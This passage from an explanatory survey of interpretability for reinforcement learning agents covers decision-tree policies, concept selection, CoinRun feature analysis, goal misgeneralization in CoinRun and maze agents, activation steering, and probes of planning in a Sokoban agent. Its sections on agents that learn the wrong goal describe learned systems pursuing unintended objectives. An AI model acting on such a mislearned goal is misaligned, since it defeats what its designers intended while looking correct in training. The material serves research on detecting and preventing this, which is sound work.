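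SYMPOL, from Marton and colleagues, does use gradients. The agent acts with crisp tests, but the gradient calculation treats them as soft. Changing the top test can send most states down a different branch, so the method increases the amount of experience it collects between updates as training goes on. The critic is again a neural network.

| Task | PPO network | SYMPOL tree | Tree copied from network |
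|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |
| Grid with a gap in the lava | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.799 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, while the copied trees averaged 291.6. The copies came from a simpler method than VIPER, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the two methods perform similarly when the trees are small. SYMPOL did best on grid environments, where tests such as "is there lava ahead?" fit the task. Lunar Lander depends on combinations of position, speed and angle, which a tree that tests one number at a time represents badly.

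None of these methods guarantees the best tree. *SPOT* (2025) notes that finding it is generally NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large problem. For small tasks with fully known rules, Vos and Verwer can compute the best tree exactly, and they found that trees with three levels of tests were often close to optimal.

### Networks that are equivalent to trees

A network can also learn a policy that is exactly a tree. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, achieve this by hiding the state from the policy and letting it ask questions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task's states, actions and rewards.)

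Suppose the maze robot's battery level runs from 0 to 1. The policy network initially receives only that range, not the exact level. It can choose a move or, for a small penalty, test whether the level is above 0.5. If it is, the network's input becomes "between 0.5 and 1", and it might then choose to go left. After each move, the range resets. To extract the tree, a program gives the network the widest range, records the test it chooses, and follows both possible results until the network chooses a move on each branch. The tree describes the policy exactly, however complicated the network's weights are.

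The critic sees the full state during training. The method works with both families, so it allows a more direct comparison than the four squares. Topin and colleagues ran each version 50 times. In a task about making items in the right order, where the best possible score is −4, the DQN version averaged −4.08 with trees 4.3 levels deep, and the PPO version averaged −4.04 with trees 4.2 levels deep. On a road with potholes, where the maximum is 50, DQN scored 46.9 with trees 5.4 levels deep, and PPO scored 45.4 with trees 1.0 level deep. The PPO trees were much easier to read but scored little more than the 45 points an agent gets by always driving in the slow, safe lane.

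Learning with a hidden state is difficult. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) found in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* that deep reinforcement learning can fail at it even on simple toy tasks.

### Policies that act through named concepts

Trees need meaningful inputs, which the pixels of an Atari screen are not. A concept-based policy first converts the screen into answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball moving left?", and then chooses an action from the answers. Someone has to decide which questions to include. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice by measuring how much two states differ in their action values:

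D(s,s′) = max |Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)|

where the maximum is over the actions. If the chosen concepts give the same answers in two states, the policy can't tell them apart, so the method picks concepts that separate states with a large D. It also requires the concepts to separate most pairs of states with different best actions. If ε is the largest D between states that the concepts confuse, the return lost is at most

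2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.99, this is 20,000 times ε, so the guarantee is very loose.

The policies are PPO networks, but the researchers train a separate Double DQN to provide the Q-values for the selection. Action values therefore help make a policy-gradient agent readable, although the agent never uses them to act. D can also be larger than the decision requires. If waiting is worth 2 at one junction and 8 at another, and the other values match, D is 6 even though going left is best at both.

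The researchers kept a quarter of the available concepts. With perfectly accurate answers, their selection beat the best of three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks, by margins ranging from 5 per cent in Boxing to 159 per cent in cart-pole, but it did poorly in Pong. With imperfect answers, it was best or close to best in all four tasks tested. They also simulated a person correcting a random half of the answers while the agent played, and their selection gave the highest reward after the corrections.

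Named inputs don't make the whole policy readable. In cart-pole, a quarter of the concepts means three, so with yes-or-no answers an observer could list the agent's choice for all eight combinations. In Pong, a quarter means 57, and two hidden layers of 256 units turn them into an action. When a network predicts the concepts, the policy receives that network's raw scores instead of yes or no, and those scores may carry information that the concepts' names don't cover.

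*Prism* (2026) tests whether concepts matter to an agent that plays Go by replacing its moves with random ones whenever a particular concept is active. For one concept, active in 15.4 per cent of positions, this cut the agent's win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent. For 60 others, the win rate fell by less than 5 percentage points. The test identifies groups of positions where good moves matter, but random moves would do damage there whatever the concept meant. Adding the concepts did not measurably reduce the performance of either PPO or DQN agents.

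### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers count a tree's nodes instead. But they can't use node counts to compare a tree with a formula or a network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measures that allow this comparison. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands for the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in memory stands for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite every policy as plain Python code, with each calculation written out, because optimised software would otherwise hide the differences between policies.

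Measuring readability by time and by size can give different results. A balanced tree with 511 tests needs only nine comparisons to reach an action, but a reader must go through all 511 tests to understand the whole policy. Trees were more readable than networks by time on simple control tasks such as cart-pole. However, a network could be more readable by size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and reward was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong. No policy simple enough to measure could solve Seaquest, even with the screen reduced to 180 numbers.

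Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against the conclusions of earlier user studies and did not test them with new readers. Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean. Renaming "pole angle" to "F7" would hardly change the time or the memory, but it would make the policy useless to a reader. The Atari trees in *ReShap* have this problem because they test 16 features, named F1 to F16, that a neural network extracts from the screen. The paper also shows its trees cut to three levels but reports scores for the full trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the smaller size of its pruned trees as evidence that they are easier to interpret, which is reasonable only if readers understand the inputs.

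### When the policy is simpler than the values

A policy can be easier to represent than its values, as the pothole road shows. The policy "always take the safe lane" is a tree with one leaf. Its expected return falls steadily from about 45 at the start to 0 at the end, so a tree that stores one number per leaf would need about 23 leaves to stay within one point of it. Vos and Verwer add that Q-learning tries to learn values for the whole state space, while policy gradient improves the policy only in the states it reaches, which makes better use of a small tree's few leaves.

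The advantage disappears when the best policy is complicated. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the directly trained tree scored 0.86 and the PPO network 0.97. A policy that scores each action can also be simpler than a tree. Kohler and colleagues show a policy for driving a car out of a valley that calculates one short weighted sum per action and picks the action with the highest sum. A tree would have to approximate the slanted boundaries between actions in steps.

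A simple policy may also be hard to find. In the frozen-lake task, the agent gets a reward only for reaching the far side, so a policy-gradient learner that never gets there has nothing to learn from. Both the tree and the PPO network failed on the largest lake, so the tree was not the cause.

Like a policy network, a readable policy also doesn't show how much worse the other actions would be.

A policy may learn behaviour that works in training but isn't what its designers wanted. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree on a grid where the goal was always in the same corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural policies failed in the same way, but they had no tree in which the researchers could have seen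 the fault beforehand. After training on grids with random layouts, SYMPOL produced a tree that recognised the goal and solved the altered grids.

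## Agents that learned the wrong goal in CoinRun and in mazes

Marton and colleagues could see from the rules in their tree that the agent followed the wall instead of looking for the goal. A neural network with the same fault scores just as well in training but has no rules to read. Researchers therefore have to look for the fault in the network's activations, or change the environment and see what the agent does. They have tried both methods on policy-gradient agents that play the platform game CoinRun and on agents that solve mazes.

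In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from scratch, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

### Features in the middle of the network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about two billion time steps. The network has no memory and receives one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time, with the player's speed drawn in a corner. Its final layer outputs the logits of nine actions and the critic's estimate of V(s). Since the coin is the only reward, V(s) can be read as the discounted probability of finishing the level. The trained agent fails about one level in 200.

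The analysis concentrates on the third of five layers of image filters. This layer has 32 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one filter responds at each place on the screen. The researchers reduced the channels to a few features in four steps:

1. Sample a few thousand frames from the agent's play.
2. Calculate how much each channel, at each place, contributed to the critic's value estimate.
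3. Apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for a small number of patterns that add up to roughly the original data. Each pattern is a weighted mix of channels. The method can't handle negative numbers, so the researchers separated the positive and negative contributions first.
4. Label each pattern by looking at the patches of screen where it responds most strongly.

In one example, the four features responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. Each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel. Factorising the contributions instead of the raw activations favours features that matter to the value estimate over those that the network computes but hardly uses for it.

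The contributions in step 2 come from a method called integrated gradients. Write A for the layer's activations and F for the function by which the later layers turn them into a value estimate. The contributions are

A × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

with the multiplication done separately for each activation. The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up the effect of each along the way. Suppose the value estimate rises by 0.1 as a coin feature's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the gradient there is zero, so an ordinary gradient map would give the coin no credit. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, 0.05, by 2 and gives the correct figure of 0.1. The contributions always add up to the value estimate minus what it would be with every activation at zero.

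The same calculation works for an action's logit, but Hilton and colleagues focus on the value estimate. The value estimate is easier to interpret than a single logit because anything that raises it is what they call "good news".

### Misjudged obstacles and edited weights

To find errors, the researchers looked for moments when the agent's advantage estimate was unusually high or low, which means something unexpected happened or the value estimate was wrong. At one such moment, the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one time step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. At another, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the buzzsaw feature responded to the player's own grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. Both errors were too brief to affect play.

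They could usually explain the failed levels too. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the player was in mid-air. With no memory of the saw, the agent steered too far right, and the saw came back into view too late. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

These are selected examples, so Hilton and colleagues also tested their labels by editing the network. If v is the list of channel weights that defines a feature, the matrix

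P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Building P into the next layer's weights makes that layer blind to the feature. Because each feature is nearly one channel, this is almost the same as cutting that channel's connections. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by what the player hit.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
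|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased the intended kind of failure. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose in the last row, probably because enemies can turn round. But the edits only partly blinded the agent. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20 per cent of levels, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit never produced more than about 50 per cent blindness without harming the agent's other abilities.

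This explanation of a policy-gradient agent relied on the critic at most stages. The researchers used it to choose which features to examine, which objects to count as good or bad news, and which moments to check for errors. The edits are the best evidence about the actor, because whether the agent fails a level depends on its actions. They show that features chosen for their effect on the value estimate can also affect the policy, at least for buzzsaws and enemies, but neither edit involved coins.

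### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found the other layers much harder to interpret, and they found no interpretable features unless they trained the agent on many levels. The layer they could interpret detects objects, and the level generator varies how objects are arranged. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually form interpretable features of a given kind, such as object detectors, if and only if its training varies things of that kind enough. A network trained on a few levels can tell them apart by accidental details, but one trained on many has to rely on things that mean the same in every level, such as enemies.

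They tested the hypothesis by choosing seven different numbers of training levels and training two agents with each number. Two researchers then judged whether eight features of each agent responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table shows the results averaged over both agents and both judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
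|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

When the network was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly as play went on, which suggests it had memorised how long each level lasts. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

The trend is clear, but the judgements behind it are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5 per cent of the features and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". One of their attempts to use it also failed. The images they generated to strongly activate a given feature were only clouds of colour, and retraining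 the agent with randomly drawn objects didn't help. They suspect that the game requires so little vision that the network can rely on small patterns of pixels however varied the pictures are.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a similar PPO agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was correct, because it rewarded only the coin. But in the training levels, an agent that went for the coin and an agent that went right would have earned the same reward.

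An agent that runs to the right hits some coins by accident, so its success rate can look respectable. *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a remedy, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept moving to the right, past the coin.

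The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also found that varying the coin's position prevents it. But it is hard to know in advance what to vary, and few designers would have thought that the length of an episode could change an agent's goal. In another of Shah and Varma's experiments, an agent gained points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields. It was trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it ate fewer apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

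Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the actor and the critic had learned the same goal. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test the actor, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The player reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. An actor with the critic's goal would have stopped just left of the wall or come back there, because the critic's estimates were highest at that spot.

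They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. "Goal" may be too strong a word for the actor, since a policy that presses "right" unless something is in the way would behave identically. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals through behaviour, without requiring the network to represent them. Either way, the critic's values were misleading about what the actor would do. Training does little to prevent such a mismatch, because the actor learns only from states it visits. Each successful training level ended at the coin, so no update covered what to do beyond the wall.

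### Whether the earlier analysis could have predicted this

Hilton's team published its agent's weights. Some of the researchers who ran the moved-coin experiment tested that agent in altered levels. It also passed the coin and went to the end of the level, unless it hit the coin on the way.

Hilton and colleagues gave a clue to the fault in their 2020 article, while explaining why some contributions had an unexpected sign. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the wall, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. The two solutions would work about equally well in ordinary levels but would give different estimates if the coin were moved. Hilton and colleagues also noted that coins never appear in the left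 half of the screen, so the network was never trained on a coin behind the player. They made both points to explain how to read attributions, and did not predict how the agent would behave.

A reader of the article would more likely have predicted the opposite, because its pictures show coins contributing positively to the critic's value estimate. The actor turned out to have learned something else. After learning of the failure, Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of their own critic. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though they acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat.

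The editing method might have done better. If an agent made blind to coins had still finished nearly every ordinary level, the researchers would have known that the agent didn't need to see the coin. This would not have proved that the agent would ignore a moved coin, because it might have relied on the wall only when it couldn't see the coin. But it would have been a good reason to try moving the coin, which is also the simplest test.

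### Predicting where a maze agent goes

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still favoured the corner unless the region was quite large.

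*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these agents, a PPO network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was placed within a region of five by five squares. In unfamiliar mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and other times heads towards the corner. The researchers used only its behaviour, action probabilities and activations, and did not need the critic.

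They first tried to predict the choice from the layout of the maze. They ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, was right 82.4 per cent of the time with just three inputs:

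- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. Its choice was therefore partly predictable, although the model still predicted it wrongly in more than one maze in six.

The third input is the most surprising, because an efficient agent would respond to the walking distance to the cheese, not the straight-line distance through the walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving out the third input lowers the accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. Among 13 agents trained with regions of different sizes, the input's weight was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

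### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. Mini and colleagues looked at these activations in mazes with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the location of the cheese, but also something else.

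A second test gave weaker results. It measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, using 11 other randomly chosen channels for comparison.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first figure is more than two-thirds of the second, but it would be close to zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese. The paper describes the result as "somewhat weaker than expected". An average over all squares may hide large effects at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

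### Steering the agent

Mini and colleagues then changed the activations by hand. Setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to +5.5 often made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese and targeted each square of the maze in turn. For a target t steps away, they took the probability of the correct action at each step of the shortest path and calculated the geometric mean:

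(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. The probability of following a whole path is much lower. On a ten-step path, a mean of 0.647 gives a 1.3 per cent chance (0.647¹⁰) of making no wrong step, and a mean of 0.695 gives 2.6 per cent. The agent can still arrive after a detour, so its success rate is higher than this, but these averages don't measure it.

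The agent was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top right corner. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, which means the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. Hilton's team also failed to find all the ways their network tracked buzzsaws.

In a second method, which did not require choosing channels, the researchers ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent was choosing its actions made it much less likely to head for the cheese in 100 test mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

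Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing one of the agent's goals. Their results fit equally well with the channels representing only where the cheese is, and later layers determining whether the agent goes there. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. The agent sometimes ignored an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

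The choice may therefore go wrong in the later layers. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines channels near the end of the same network that indicate a direction to move in. Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is inside the region used in training, but often leads to the top right-hand corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

### An agent with several targets

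*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, tried to extend the cheese-channel result to a game with more than one target. In Heist, the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The PPO network used the same channels for all the targets, at different levels of activation. When the researcher put different targets in the same place and replayed the same moves, the activations in two of the layers rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931.

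The channels may have been missing because one channel can mix several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activations from the list. The thesis trained five for each of two layers. The reconstructions were accurate enough for the agent to play about as well as before, but no feature stood for a single target.

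Steering with vectors worked much less well here than in the cheese maze. Shifting every activation in one layer by the same amount was cruder but very effective. In a cross-shaped maze with one target in each arm and no locks, the agent normally took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. After the researcher added 4.8 to every activation, it took the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52 per cent of the time. Strongly negative activations probably mark the regions the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Adding a constant would therefore imitate a later stage of the game. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the maze made the agent choose the fourth every time.

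The thesis acknowledges that the explanation doesn't account for the red key, and most of the results come from one saved copy of one small network. The experiment still limits the conclusions we can draw from the cheese channels, because another PPO agent in a similar maze stored its targets differently.

In most work with sparse autoencoders, the only aims are to reconstruct the activations and to keep the list of active features short. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a third aim, which is to predict the policy's logits from the features. Training minimises

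‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

where h is the network's internal representation of a decision, z the list of features, and ℓ the logits. The symbols ĥ and ℓ̂ stand for the reconstructions from z, and α is 0.1. This ties the features to the actor, whereas the CoinRun analysis had selected them by their effect on the critic. Features that predict the logits need not be what the network itself uses to compute them, so they still need testing with interventions.

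### Predicting the goal from the training history

Another way to anticipate a wrong goal is to study how training produces it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had generalised by colour instead of shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 PPO agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with different objects. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects 100 times. The two studies used different mazes, objects and networks, so the preference seems to depend on details of the set-up. Chance also matters, since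 *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which began as an attempt to reproduce the yellow gem result, found that about one agent in 500 was an outlier in how it had learned to solve the task.

The choices of each agent were nevertheless consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

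1 / (1 + e^(−(score(A) − score(B))))

so a lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining quarter 89.73 per cent of the time, although training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects.

The preferences also depended on the order of training. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new one much less. For instance, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would value crosses but place hardly any value on black.

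Brown and Young predict such preferences by describing an agent with a few numbers and simulating how policy-gradient training would change them at each stage. The predictions matched the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training the method had not been fitted to. The method explains a policy-gradient agent without using its critic or activations, but it requires a record of how the agent was trained. It has worked only in small mazes where the researchers knew which features mattered.

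### Whether value-based agents fail in the same way

The moved-coin and maze experiments all used PPO, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a value-based agent. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a DQN alongside PPO agents in CoinRun, but on only ten levels and for a million steps each. Hilton's team found that agents memorise their training levels even when there are 100 of them, so this comparison is weak evidence about the goals agents learn.

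There are good reasons to expect the same failure from Q-learning. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that any method that aims for the highest average return can fail this way. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and training stops within ε of the best possible average. If α is no greater than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. For example, if the coin is moved in 1 per cent of levels, ignoring those levels lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The proof makes no assumption about the algorithm, so it covers Q-learning too, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

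The paper proposes choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. Levels with a moved coin then become more common for as long as the agent ignores the coin. In theory, an agent trained to minimise its worst shortfall can't fail this way. In experiments, current versions of the method reduced the failure but didn't always prevent it.

The CoinRun critic is more direct evidence. Like a Q-network, it learned to predict future reward, and it learned to ignore the coin. This did not make its predictions worse in training, where the wall was as good a sign of reward as the coin. A Q-learner's values could likewise be accurate in every ordinary level without revealing that it had learned the wrong goal. Once someone moved the coin, the values would show a high expected reward at the end of the level and none for the coin. Because the agent would act on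 those values, they would at least show where it was going, which the PPO agent's critic did not.

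## An agent that plans in the box-pushing game Sokoban

Researchers have read a policy-gradient agent's intended route from its activations, then made it take another route by editing those activations. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Playing well therefore seems to require thinking ahead.

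### An agent that benefits from waiting

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting what the game will do next. Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), consists mainly of memory layers laid out like the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, one per channel. It updates a square's numbers using information mainly from that square and its immediate neighbours.

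The best-studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. If i is the encoded board, s the memory and f one pass through the three layers, the update is

s_t = f( f( f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Each pass is called a tick. After the third tick, a final block turns the memory into action probabilities and an estimate of V(s). Guez and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method.

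After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels, while an agent built to simulate future moves solved 84 per cent. The first agent had trained on levels with four boxes, but it solved only 3.5 per cent fewer levels when there were seven. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler memory network did not improve when made to wait.

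Guez and colleagues treat these abilities as signs of planning, which they deliberately define by behaviour, not by what happens inside the network. But the same behaviour could have other causes. For example, waiting might help even a network that applies a rule of thumb, because information needs several ticks to spread across the board. This matters because the explanation "It moved the box left so that it could later push it down to the target" is correct only if something in the network represents the later push and affects the earlier one.

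### Reading future moves from the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a representation in a DRC agent they had trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and tested two concepts:

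- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the level ended.

They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. For each value k, a probe has a list of weights w_k. It multiplies these by the 32 activations g at one square, adds up the results to get a score,

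l_k = w_k · g

and predicts the value with the highest score. Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it can't do much calculation of its own. The training data came from 3,000 levels and the test data from another 1,000.

The researchers used the macro F1 score because accuracy would be misleading when the agent never revisits most squares. Macro F1 is the average of five scores, one for each value, that each take into account both false alarms and misses. If 80 per cent of the labels were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would have an accuracy of 80 per cent but a macro F1 of only 0.18.

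For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board instead of the memory. The memory probes did far better, so the network had computed something about its future moves that a linear probe could not get from the board. Letting the memory probes also read the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which indicates that the network stores the information about each square at that square.

This is not yet evidence of a plan. The memory might contain some other useful fact, such as which squares lie between a box and a target, and a probe could predict the agent's moves from that fact even if the agent doesn't use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what the mere presence of information in a network proves.

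### Watching a plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They redrew the arrows after every tick and saw the paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often with several paths growing at once. Computer scientists call this strategy bidirectional search.

Some plans changed in ways that suggest the network evaluates them. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it for the next push. Over the following ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. The network also formed plans on boards with extra boxes, and even on boards with the agent removed.

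These are selected examples, many from levels designed to make plans easy to see. A broader test used 1,000 levels in which the agent had to stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks. As the ticks passed, the plan decoded by the probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately. Among copies of the network saved during training, those that benefited more from extra thinking time also tended to have memory that better predicted future moves.

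### Changing the route

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. To make the network represent value k at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the probe's score for k by the sum of the squared weights. If the agent uses the same representation to choose its moves, its route should change too.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. The routes were for the agent itself in one set of levels and for a box in the other. Each set contained 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table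 also shows the results for probes with random weights, scaled to a similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | Agent rerouted, random weights | Box rerouted | Box rerouted, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some cases, though their success varied greatly between sets of random weights. Any large disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. But edits made with the trained probes worked much more often, especially in the third layer. The Sokoban edits changed how the agent reached the same result, whereas the edits to the maze agent had changed where it went.

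The probes and interventions are more convincing together, because the probes show what the activations represent and the interventions show that the agent's behaviour depends on them.

### A harder test

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on another DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using standard difficult levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. To edit the activations more precisely, they raised the chosen direction's score to a set level and reduced the other values' scores to zero.

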